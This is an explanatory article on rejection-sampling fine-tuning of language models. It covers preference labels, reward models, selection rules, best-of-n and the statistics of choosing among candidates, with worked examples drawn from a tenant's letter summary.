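# Rejection sampling for language model fine-tuning with human or model preference labels, and the cost of human labelling

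## Preference labels, reward models and fine-tuning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a language model writes several responses to the same prompt, a person or another model selects the best, and developers train the model further on the selected responses. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the method among the most widely used and worst documented ways of fitting models to human preferences. OpenAI used it for the question-answering model WebGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2 Chat.

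A model trained only on web pages and books continues text. To make it answer requests, developers need many examples of requests with good answers, which people are slow to write. Rejection sampling addresses this shortage. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that picking the best of several responses is much easier than writing a good one.

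One small case can carry the concepts. A tenant pastes in a letter from a housing association and asks a chatbot to summarise it. According to the letter, the lift will be out of service from 3 to 14 March, and residents who cannot manage the stairs should ring the office by 24 February. The model produces four candidates, meaning four responses to the same prompt:

- A gives the dates and the deadline in two sentences.
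- B is one line about lift repairs in March, true but without the deadline.
- C contains everything in A, spread over three paragraphs.
- D reads as well as A but puts the deadline at 24 March.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws an end marker. Since every token has a probability given the ones before it, the whole response has one too, the product of them all:

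$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. For each letter, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible summaries. A, B, C and D are four draws from that distribution, made with the same model and the same request.

A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities:

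$$P_T(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens could open the summary, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87% and the last token's falls below 2%, while at T = 2 the three probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes this adjustment as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the model's distribution unchanged, a very high one makes all tokens nearly equally likely, and at 0 the most likely token is always chosen.

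At temperature 0 the four summaries would be identical, leaving nothing to choose between, and at a very high temperature most of them would be gibberish. Lambert reports that rejection sampling commonly uses temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes given responses to given prompts more probable. The training software computes a loss, a number that is smaller when the model does better, and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce it. For SFT the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target response, which splits into a sum over tokens:

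$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If the target is the three-token response "Lift closed March" and the model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response has probability 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. If an update raises the last token's probability to 0.5, the response's probability doubles to 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.61. The loss uses logarithms for convenience. Patel calculates that with a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, a nine-token sentence has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is awkward to compute with, while the logarithm of each token's probability is only −10.37.

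This is the same loss developers use in pretraining on web text, but the dataset is far smaller and better. In SFT, they also normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write summaries rather than to predict the housing association letters in the prompts.

The formula is the same wherever the target came from. It applies to a professional writer's summary and to the model's own candidate A, and it would apply to D as well. If the selector misses the wrong deadline, SFT makes that deadline more probable.

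### Forms of preference label

A preference label is a record that one response was better than others, or a rating of one response. Annotators, who are paid to give these labels, could judge the four summaries in several ways.

| Form of label | What the annotator records | Pairwise comparisons it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A is better than B | 1 |
| Best of several | A is the best of the four | 3 |
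| Ranking | A, then C, then B, then D | 6 |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | A 5, C 4, B 4, D 1 | 5, because B and C tie |

A ranking of n responses implies n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt reuse the same few responses, so they are less informative than the same number of pairs from different prompts. Lambert reports that the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were independent, so the developers kept all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged over them.

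Annotators who choose between two responses often also record how strongly they prefer their choice. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic used eight points in early work, and an even number rules out ties. Most developers discard the strength and keep only the winner. Meta used it to train Llama 2's reward models, requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

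All the comparative forms judge responses only relative to each other, which matters a good deal for rejection sampling. If all four summaries had the deadline wrong, an annotator could still pick the best one, and a model that learns from comparisons could still learn something true from that choice. But SFT on the chosen summary would teach the error. Only the rating would show the problem, because all four summaries would get low scores.

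### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons have to become scores before a machine can apply them to new responses. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests that also serves for ranking sports teams. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that the chance of A being preferred to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

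Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so a score of 2.1 has no meaning by itself. For the same reason, comparisons within one prompt do not directly show how a summary of this letter should score against a summary of another.

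A reward model is one that developers fit to this formula. They usually start from a language model and add a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response. For each labelled pair, the loss is −log P(winner ≻ loser). Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7, and an annotator prefers A. The predicted chance of that choice is σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training uses the slope of the loss to raise A's score and lower B's, each in proportion to the 62% gap between the predicted chance and 100%. With a step size of 1, the scores move to 0.82 and 0.08, the predicted chance rises to 68%, and the loss falls to 0.39. After a second step the chance is 80%, and the next adjustment would be a third the size of the first. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the scores themselves, so each correction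 also shifts the scores of other responses, which is how a reward model learns to score responses no annotator has seen.

When annotators disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two responses' rewards. If 80 out of 100 people prefer A to B, that gap is log(80/20), or about 1.39. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. Developers commonly make only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

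The formula extends to a choice among several responses: the probability that a response is chosen first is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses. If the fitted scores are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for C, 0 for B and −1.39 for D, A beats C in 67% of comparisons, B in 80% and D in 94%. An annotator who sees all four picks A only 55% of the time, because each of the other three has some chance of being chosen. C would come first in 28% of cases, B in 14% and D, which gives the wrong deadline, in about 3%. A selector that usually prefers the better summary in every pair can therefore still choose a worse one for the training data nearly half the time.

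Giving each response a single score is a strong assumption. If half the annotators always prefer a short summary, A, and the other half always prefer a long one, C, the best fit gives A and C equal scores, as it would if every annotator were indifferent between them. Lambert describes reward modelling as, at best, compressing many dimensions of preference into one number.

### Reward models, judge models and verifiers

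Three kinds of automated system can select responses in place of an annotator. One is the reward model described above, which is trained on preference labels that developers must first obtain.

A judge model is a general language model that developers prompt to compare or grade responses, without further training. A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, contains instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the two responses, give a brief explanation, and then return a verdict of A, B or a tie. The judge's standards come from these written instructions and from its own training. Developers often run judges at temperature 0 so that repeated gradings vary less.

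A verifier is a program that checks whether a response is correct. In mathematics, it can compare the final number with a known answer. For a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, it can check the first letters. For the tenant's letter, a program could test whether "24 February" appears in the summary, which would reject B and D. But it would also pass a nonsensical paragraph containing the date, and it could not rank A above C. Older papers use the word differently. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used it for a trained model that predicts whether a solution is right, and such a model can make mistakes that an exact check of the final number cannot.

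### KL divergence, RLHF and DPO

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

$$D_{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{new}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the model is unchanged, and is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the model originally produced each of the four summaries 25% of the time, and after training produces A 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.45 nats.

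In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Then, in repeated rounds, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model discourages the language model from drifting into odd text that merely scores well.

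Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It calculates the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula from the language model's own probabilities. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. Training widens the gap in score between the preferred response and the rejected one.

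### The method and the question it raises

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler than either. Developers collect prompts and sample n candidates for each at a temperature that gives some variety. A selector compares the candidates and keeps the best one, or all that are good enough. The developers then fine-tune the model on only the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss, and may start another round from the updated model. Sampling and selection take most of the work. In Patel's example, developers sample ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts, so they generate a million responses to get 100,000 training examples. If people do the selecting, they have to read all million responses, and Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a small one. A reward model needs human labels only for its own training, and a judge model or a verifier may need none, but each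 replaces the annotator's standard with its own.

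## The procedure from candidates to training data

One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning has four steps: choosing M prompts, sampling n candidate responses for each, scoring or comparing the M × n responses to decide which to keep, and fine-tuning on the ones kept. Every step has settings, and Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, leaves most of them for readers to determine by experiment.

### Settings

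The simplest source of prompts is the set that developers already used for SFT, though Lambert warns that reusing it can cause some overfitting. The prompts need no answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) took 88,334 questions in mathematics, science and programming from a public dataset and discarded their answers. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) drew 2,048 prompts for each round from a pool of about 82,000 from chats.

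The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* gives a range of 10 to 30 or more for n, the number of candidates per prompt, because a choice among fewer is noisy. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, a guide to the company's training software, uses eight candidates and keeps one. Each added candidate raises the expected score of the best one, but by less than the one before. When Dong and colleagues raised n from 8 to 32, training time rose only from 5 hours to about 7, because the model converged in fewer rounds. They used a reward model to select responses; annotators would have had more than twice as many responses to read, even with fewer rounds.

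The same researchers found, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with n = 8, that a higher sampling temperature lowered the candidates' rewards but made the trained model's text more varied. Before training, the best of eight candidates had an average reward of 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. After training, the models' own responses averaged nearly the same, at 2.20 and 2.14. Raising n to 32 at a temperature of 1.0 increased the trained model's average reward to 2.29. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature that still gives sensible text, with a larger n to make up for the lower scores.

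Developers usually clean the data before or after selection. Two identical candidates in the training set give that response double weight in the loss, so developers may remove duplicates or keep only one response per prompt. Lee and Liang also removed responses with unfinished reasoning or no final answer before any judging. In an early run of RAFT, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon used both throughout its responses. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the kept responses became less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones. They could do this because sampling and training are separate stages, which leaves a finished dataset to inspect before training.

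The last setting is which model to train. In a single round, it is normally the one that generated the candidates. Over several rounds, RAFT continues each time from the latest model. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source training library that does the same. The candidates can also come from a different model. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a weaker model with 2.7 billion parameters, on responses selected from LLaMA's. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, but only to 0.21 when it was trained on its own selected responses. If people selected the responses, developers can therefore use the same labels to train several models.

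### Best per prompt and best overall

Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored candidates for each. One selection rule keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and the other keeps the five highest-scoring candidates across all prompts.

| Prompt | Scores of the four candidates | Best per prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
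| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules give five training examples. Best overall has a slightly higher average score, 0.78 against 0.76, but it takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a score of 0.7 means the same for one prompt as for another. It often does not when the reward model was trained on comparisons within prompts. If the reward model scored every response to the fifth prompt 0.3 higher, all comparisons within that prompt would stay the same, and best per prompt would keep the same five responses. But best overall would now keep two responses to the fifth prompt, one to the third and none to the first. Dong and colleagues use best per prompt for this reason.

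Best overall suits scores with a fixed meaning, such as ratings against a written standard or the share of tests that a program passes. It then leaves out prompts that the model answered badly. Dong and colleagues point out that it also needs fewer samples, because developers can generate one response for each of many prompts and keep the top fraction. However, even when scores are comparable across prompts, it favours easy prompts, where high scores are common. If annotators only pick the best of four candidates, they produce no scores, so developers can use best per prompt but not best overall.

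### Minimum-quality thresholds

Best per prompt always keeps one response for each prompt, even if all four summaries of the letter have the wrong deadline. A minimum score prevents this. In Lambert's example, best per prompt with a minimum of 0.7 drops the fifth prompt and leaves four examples with an average of 0.8. Like best overall, a threshold needs scores that mean the same thing across prompts, but annotators can supply a threshold cheaply by marking whether their chosen response is good enough to use.

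Developers can also select by threshold alone, keeping every response that scores above it. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline. They rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and trained on every response above 0.7. A judge model preferred the resulting model's summaries of forum posts to the reference summaries 34% of the time, compared with 54% for a model trained on the single best candidate per prompt. On chat prompts, the figures were 16% and 25%. They tested only one cut-off in one round, so the results are evidence against 0.7 on that scale more than against thresholds in general.

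Lee and Liang found a similar drawback to keeping every acceptable answer. They prompted the language model itself to check each answer in three ways: whether the question could be guessed from the answer, whether the answer contained errors, and whether it solved the problem completely. At the strictest setting, the model ran each check five times, and an answer had to pass all fifteen. Training on only the first passing answer of the eight to each mathematics question raised scores on two held-out competitions by an average of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for training on all passing answers. Questions with many passing answers, which are likely to be the easier ones, take up more of the larger dataset.

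A strict threshold can also leave too little to train on. With one answer per mathematics question, repeating each check five times instead of three cut the average gain from 3.6 points to 1.5. With eight answers per question, the same change raised the gain from 4.1 points to 8.4, because more questions still had an answer that passed. The pattern was much weaker in programming, where one answer per question did almost as well as eight under the strictest checks.

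### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses the same sampling and scoring as rejection sampling but doesn't fine-tune the model. The system generates n candidates for each user request and shows only the best. In rejection sampling, the sampling and scoring happen before release, and the fine-tuned model then generates one response per request. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n.

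The trained model may retain only part of the reward gained by selecting the best candidate. In Dong and colleagues' run with eight candidates at a temperature of 0.85, the starting model's responses averaged a reward of 0.77, and the best of eight averaged 2.91. After all rounds of training, single responses from the trained model averaged 2.18.

Lee and Liang applied their strictest checks either to training data or to answers at the time of use. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, fine-tuning gave 69.3% and 46.0% on the two competitions, and checking at the time of use gave 68.0% and 45.3%. These differences are too small to establish which approach is more accurate, but the fine-tuned model needs only one call per problem, while checking at the time of use took up to 168 (8 to write answers and 160 to check them). Best-of-n is also impractical with human selectors,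 since somebody would have to read n candidates before each reply.

### Rejection sampling in statistics

Rejection sampling in statistics has a more exact aim: to produce draws from a target distribution p by filtering draws from another distribution q. It requires a constant M large enough that M·q(y) is at least p(y) for every possible y. The procedure draws y from q, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and keeps y if

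$$u < \frac{p(y)}{M\,q(y)}$$

The probability of drawing a given y and then keeping it is q(y) times this ratio, or p(y)/M. The kept draws therefore follow the distribution p exactly.

Suppose the chatbot produces each of the four summaries of the letter 25% of the time, and the target is 70% for A and 10% for each of the others. The smallest possible M is 0.7/0.25, or 2.8. With this M, the procedure keeps A every time and each of the others one time in seven. Out of 700 draws, with 175 of each summary, it keeps 175 copies of A and 25 each of B, C and D. A makes up 70% of those 250. D, with its wrong deadline, still makes up 10%, because the target assigns it that share.

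Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually selects responses without a target distribution or a random draw. Keeping the best response per prompt gives the same result every time for the same candidates and scores, except when there are ties. The resulting distribution depends on the number of candidates per prompt, n, and on the selector.

### The acceptance rule of RSO

Liu and colleagues' own method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), brings the random draw back. Its target is the distribution with the highest average reward after a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. That distribution has a known form, in which the original probability of each response is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

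$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, q(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here q is the original model, r is the reward and Z is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the smallest valid M is e^(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward, so Z cancels when the formula goes into the statistical rule. A candidate stays if the random number is below

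$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

In Lambert's example, the third prompt's candidates have rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. With β = 0.5, their chances of being accepted on the first pass are 1, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.67. The software then removes the accepted candidates, finds the highest reward among the rest and makes another pass, repeating this until it has enough. If the first pass accepts the candidates with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the chances for those with 0.4 and 0.3 rise to 1 and 0.82.

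The value of β expresses how far developers trust the reward model:

| β | Score 0.9 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

As β approaches 0, each pass accepts only the highest-scoring candidate, which is the same as simply picking the best one or the best few. Every candidate is accepted when β is very large. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the forum summaries and got the best results at 0.5. They sampled 64 candidates per prompt and kept 8. The match to the target is exact only with an unlimited number of candidates, because the software has to take r_max from the ones it has.

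RSO turns its kept responses into preference pairs for a loss like DPO's instead of using them as SFT targets, so it is not rejection-sampling fine-tuning as defined here. Its results therefore provide little direct evidence about which responses to use for SFT, but they do bear on whether the random acceptance rule chooses useful responses. With the same loss, a judge model preferred the summaries to the reference text 71.9% of the time when the pairs came from the acceptance rule, and 69.0% when they came from unselected samples. The gap was wider when human raters chose among three systems' summaries. They picked the summary from the system trained with the acceptance rule in 48% of cases, and the one from the system trained on unselected samples in 10%.

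### The random-selection control

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can improve it even if nobody selects the correct ones, so a gain after rejection-sampling fine-tuning may not come from the selection. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one response to each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned the model on the responses without checking whether any were right. The share of test problems that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tried improved. Changing the original model's temperature raised its score to at most 43.5%. Training on responses sampled at a temperature of 2.0 raised it to 48.1%, even though about 62% of those responses contained no usable code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to changes in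 how the model spreads probability over tokens, and much less to correct programs in the training data.

Lambert's proposed control separates the effect of selecting candidates from the effect of fine-tuning on generated candidates at all. The accompanying code generates, scores and stores candidates for GSM8K problems once, then trains one model on the best candidate per prompt and another on a random candidate per prompt. A second pair of models compares the best responses across all prompts with the same number of random ones. If the selected set does no better than its random counterpart, either the reward model's scores don't separate good candidates from bad or the candidates hardly differ. The control requires one more fine-tuning run and no labels. When people select the candidates, the improvement over the control shows the benefit of paying for their labels.

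Lee and Liang ran a comparable test, training Qwen3-4B on unfiltered answers and on answers from nine versions of their filter. The figures are average changes from the starting model, in percentage points, on two held-out tests per subject.

| Subject | Unfiltered | Filtered, lowest to highest | Filters that beat unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +1.5 to +8.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Science | +3.3 | +2.3 to +6.6 | 4 of 9 |
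| Programming | −1.6 | −1.3 to +4.2 | 9 of 9 |

Selection clearly helped in programming and usually in mathematics. In science, most versions of the filter did worse than no filter, although all of them would have looked successful if compared only with the starting model. The highest figure in each row also overstates the filter's benefit, because it is the best of nine attempts. A filter also drops any question whose answers all fail, so the unfiltered data covered more questions, and the comparison mixes the quality of the answers with the range of questions. Lambert's per-prompt control avoids this by using the same prompts and the same number of responses on both sides.

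## How choosing among n candidates changes the model

How much selection can improve a model depends on how many candidates the selector compares and how often it picks the better one. If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of the selected responses exactly, the effects of both could be calculated with basic probability. Fine-tuning does not reproduce it exactly, so these calculations describe the training data better than they describe the trained model.

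### An error-free selector

Suppose the selector always picks the best candidate and no two responses tie. For a given prompt, let u be a response's quantile, the share of the model's own responses that it beats. The best of n candidates has a quantile below u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is the factor by which selection changes each response's probability (strictly, its density):

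$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = n\,u(y)^{\,n-1}\,P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

With four candidates, the very best responses become four times as probable, a median response becomes half as probable, and a response that beats only a tenth of the others becomes 1/250 as probable. Responses above u = 0.63, the top 37%, gain probability and the rest lose it. With 64 candidates, only the top 6% gain probability.

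Scores affect the result only through their order, so an annotator who picks the best candidate without scoring any of them changes the distribution exactly as a reward model with the same preferences would. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the selected distribution also maximises the average of log u, where u is the fraction of responses that a response beats, minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1/(n − 1). The logarithm makes bad responses count heavily. Going from beating 1% of responses to beating 2% raises log u as much as going from 50% to 100%, so picking the best of n mainly removes bad responses. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same form of the distribution to train a model so that the best of its n responses is good, rather than its average response.

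The response selected from n candidates beats a fresh one from the original model with probability n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, and the selected response wins whenever the best is one of the n candidates.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the selected responses, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so

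$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | Chance of beating a fresh response | KL divergence, in nats | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

The last column assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. Each row has four times as many candidates to read as the one before, but the first step adds 1.03 standard deviations, the second 0.74 and the third 0.57. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar result under strong assumptions. It finds that, for large n, picking the best response acts like multiplying each response's probability by e raised to a multiple of its reward, and that this multiple grows only with the square root of log n.

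### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove both formulas for scores that vary continuously, which rules out drawing the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula is only an upper bound for language models in general, although researchers had often treated it as exact. A real model can give some responses a substantial probability, and once the best response appears in nearly every set of candidates, adding more candidates has almost no effect. In their simplest example, where a model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

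Suppose the model produces each of the four summaries of the tenant's letter 25% of the time, and the selector ranks them A, C, B, D. The best of four draws is A 68% of the time, C 25%, B 6% and D 0.4%. The divergence is 0.59 nats, slightly less than the 0.64 given by the formula. With 64 draws, the best is almost always A, and the divergence is 1.39 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

Summaries of several sentences can be worded in so many ways that the KL formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. With 16 candidates and no response more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. But when they prompted Gemma 9B, an open Google model, with questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high at n = 20. The win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an upper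 bound, since repeated responses produce ties. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same KL bound in a different way and adds bounds for other measures of divergence.

### Win rate for a given change in the model

A small KL divergence is a rough sign that fine-tuning has left a model's other abilities alone, so developers want the highest win rate they can get for the divergence they accept. Gui and colleagues derive the best achievable win rate at each level of divergence and find that picking the best of n always comes within one percentage point of it, with the widest gap at n = 2. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the model, picking the best of n and maximising reward within a KL limit become equivalent as n grows very large. Both results measure success by the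 selector's own scores, and picking the best of n passes the selector's faults on to the model just as efficiently, which is how over-optimisation arises.

Beirami and colleagues also analyse a rule in which the selector reads responses one at a time and keeps the first that passes a threshold. If a share w of responses passes, the selector reads 1/w responses on average. The kept response beats a fresh one with probability 1 − w/2, and the divergence is log(1/w).

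| Rule | Responses read, on average | Chance of beating a fresh response | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| First response in the top 53% | 1.9 | 74% | 0.64 |
| First response in the top 25% | 4 | 87.5% | 1.39 |

Choosing the best of four wins more often than using a threshold does for the same change in the model, but the threshold wins more often for the same amount of reading. This would favour thresholds where annotators' time is the main expense, except that an annotator would have to recognise a response in the top quarter without seeing the others. Choosing among candidates avoids that difficulty.

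### A fallible selector

People and reward models make mistakes, which changes how much n matters. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study models that developers retrain on outputs picked by users. Their motivating case is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request. They assume that the selector follows the Bradley-Terry model, extended to more than two candidates, so the chance of picking a candidate with reward r is proportional to e^r.

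Suppose 20% of a model's responses are good, and the selector picks a good one over a bad one three times in four. A good response then has a weight e^r of 3, and a bad one has a weight of 1. With two candidates, both are good 4% of the time, and one is good and one bad 32% of the time. The selector picks the good response in three quarters of the mixed pairs, so the good share of the training data is 4% + 24%, or 28%.

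With four candidates, the calculation runs over the possible numbers of good ones:

| Good candidates among the four | Probability | Chance of picking a good one | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 3/6 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 6/8 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 9/10 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2% |

The total is 34%. An error-free selector fails only when all the candidates are bad, so it would pick a good one 36% of the time with two candidates and 59% with four.

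| n | Good share, fallible selector | Good share, error-free selector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 16 | 41% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 43% | 100% |

The fallible selector's chance of picking a good candidate has a limit because a larger set also contains more bad candidates that it can choose by mistake. In a very large set, a fifth of the candidates are good and have weight 3, and the rest are bad and have weight 1, so the chance of picking a good one is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. Going from four candidates to sixteen adds 38 percentage points for the error-free selector but only 7 for the fallible one, and an annotator would have four times as much to read.

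A more accurate selector increases the share of good responses more. If it preferred the good response nine times in ten, choosing among four candidates would make 47% of the selected responses good, a higher share than the less accurate selector could reach with any number of candidates.

The ceiling also depends on the selector making a single choice from the whole set. An annotator could instead compare the four candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each winner of the first two comparisons is good 28% of the time, and the winner of a final between them is good 38% of the time, compared with 34% for a single choice. This improvement requires the annotator's mistakes to be independent across comparisons. An annotator who never checks dates is as likely to miss the wrong deadline in the final as in the first comparison.

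### Repeated rounds

If the selector makes no errors, a response at quantile u under the starting model moves to quantile uⁿ after one round and (uⁿ)ⁿ after two. Sessa and colleagues point out that t rounds of picking the best of n are therefore equivalent to one round of picking the best of nᵗ from the starting model. Three rounds with four candidates each match one round with 64, and the selector reads 12 responses per prompt instead of 64.

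With a fallible selector, further rounds can pass the ceiling that extra candidates cannot. These are the good shares in the example above, with the 75% selector:

| Round | Four candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 34% | 43% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 72% | 87% |
| 4 | 86% | 95% |

Two rounds with four candidates each require the selector to read eight responses per prompt, and they raise the share of good responses to 53%. A single round cannot raise it above 43%, however many responses the selector reads. The second round starts from a model that already writes more good responses, so the selector has fewer bad ones to pick by mistake.

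With very many candidates, each round multiplies every response's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds the distribution is

$$P_t(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}$$

This has the same form as RSO's target, the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β, where the multiplier is e^(r/β). Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds of selection are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. They find this surprising because SFT on the selected candidates includes neither a reward nor a penalty. But RLHF developers set β once and training settles at that optimum, whereas the implied penalty in repeated selection weakens with each round, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, and approaches zero unless selection stops.

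Ferbach and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain from each round, which depends on how much the responses differ:

$$E_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; E_t[e^r] + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

In the example, e^r has a mean of 1.4, a variance of 0.64 and a maximum of 3. With four candidates, the guaranteed gain is 0.16, which corresponds to a good share of 28%; the actual share is 34%. As the number of candidates grows, the gain approaches the variance divided by the mean. The variance is highest when half the responses are good, so the four-candidate column rises by 19 points in the second and third rounds but only 14 in the first and fourth. If all the candidates for a prompt are equal in quality, the variance is zero and selection doesn't improve the model, but the annotator still has to read them.

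### Loss of diversity

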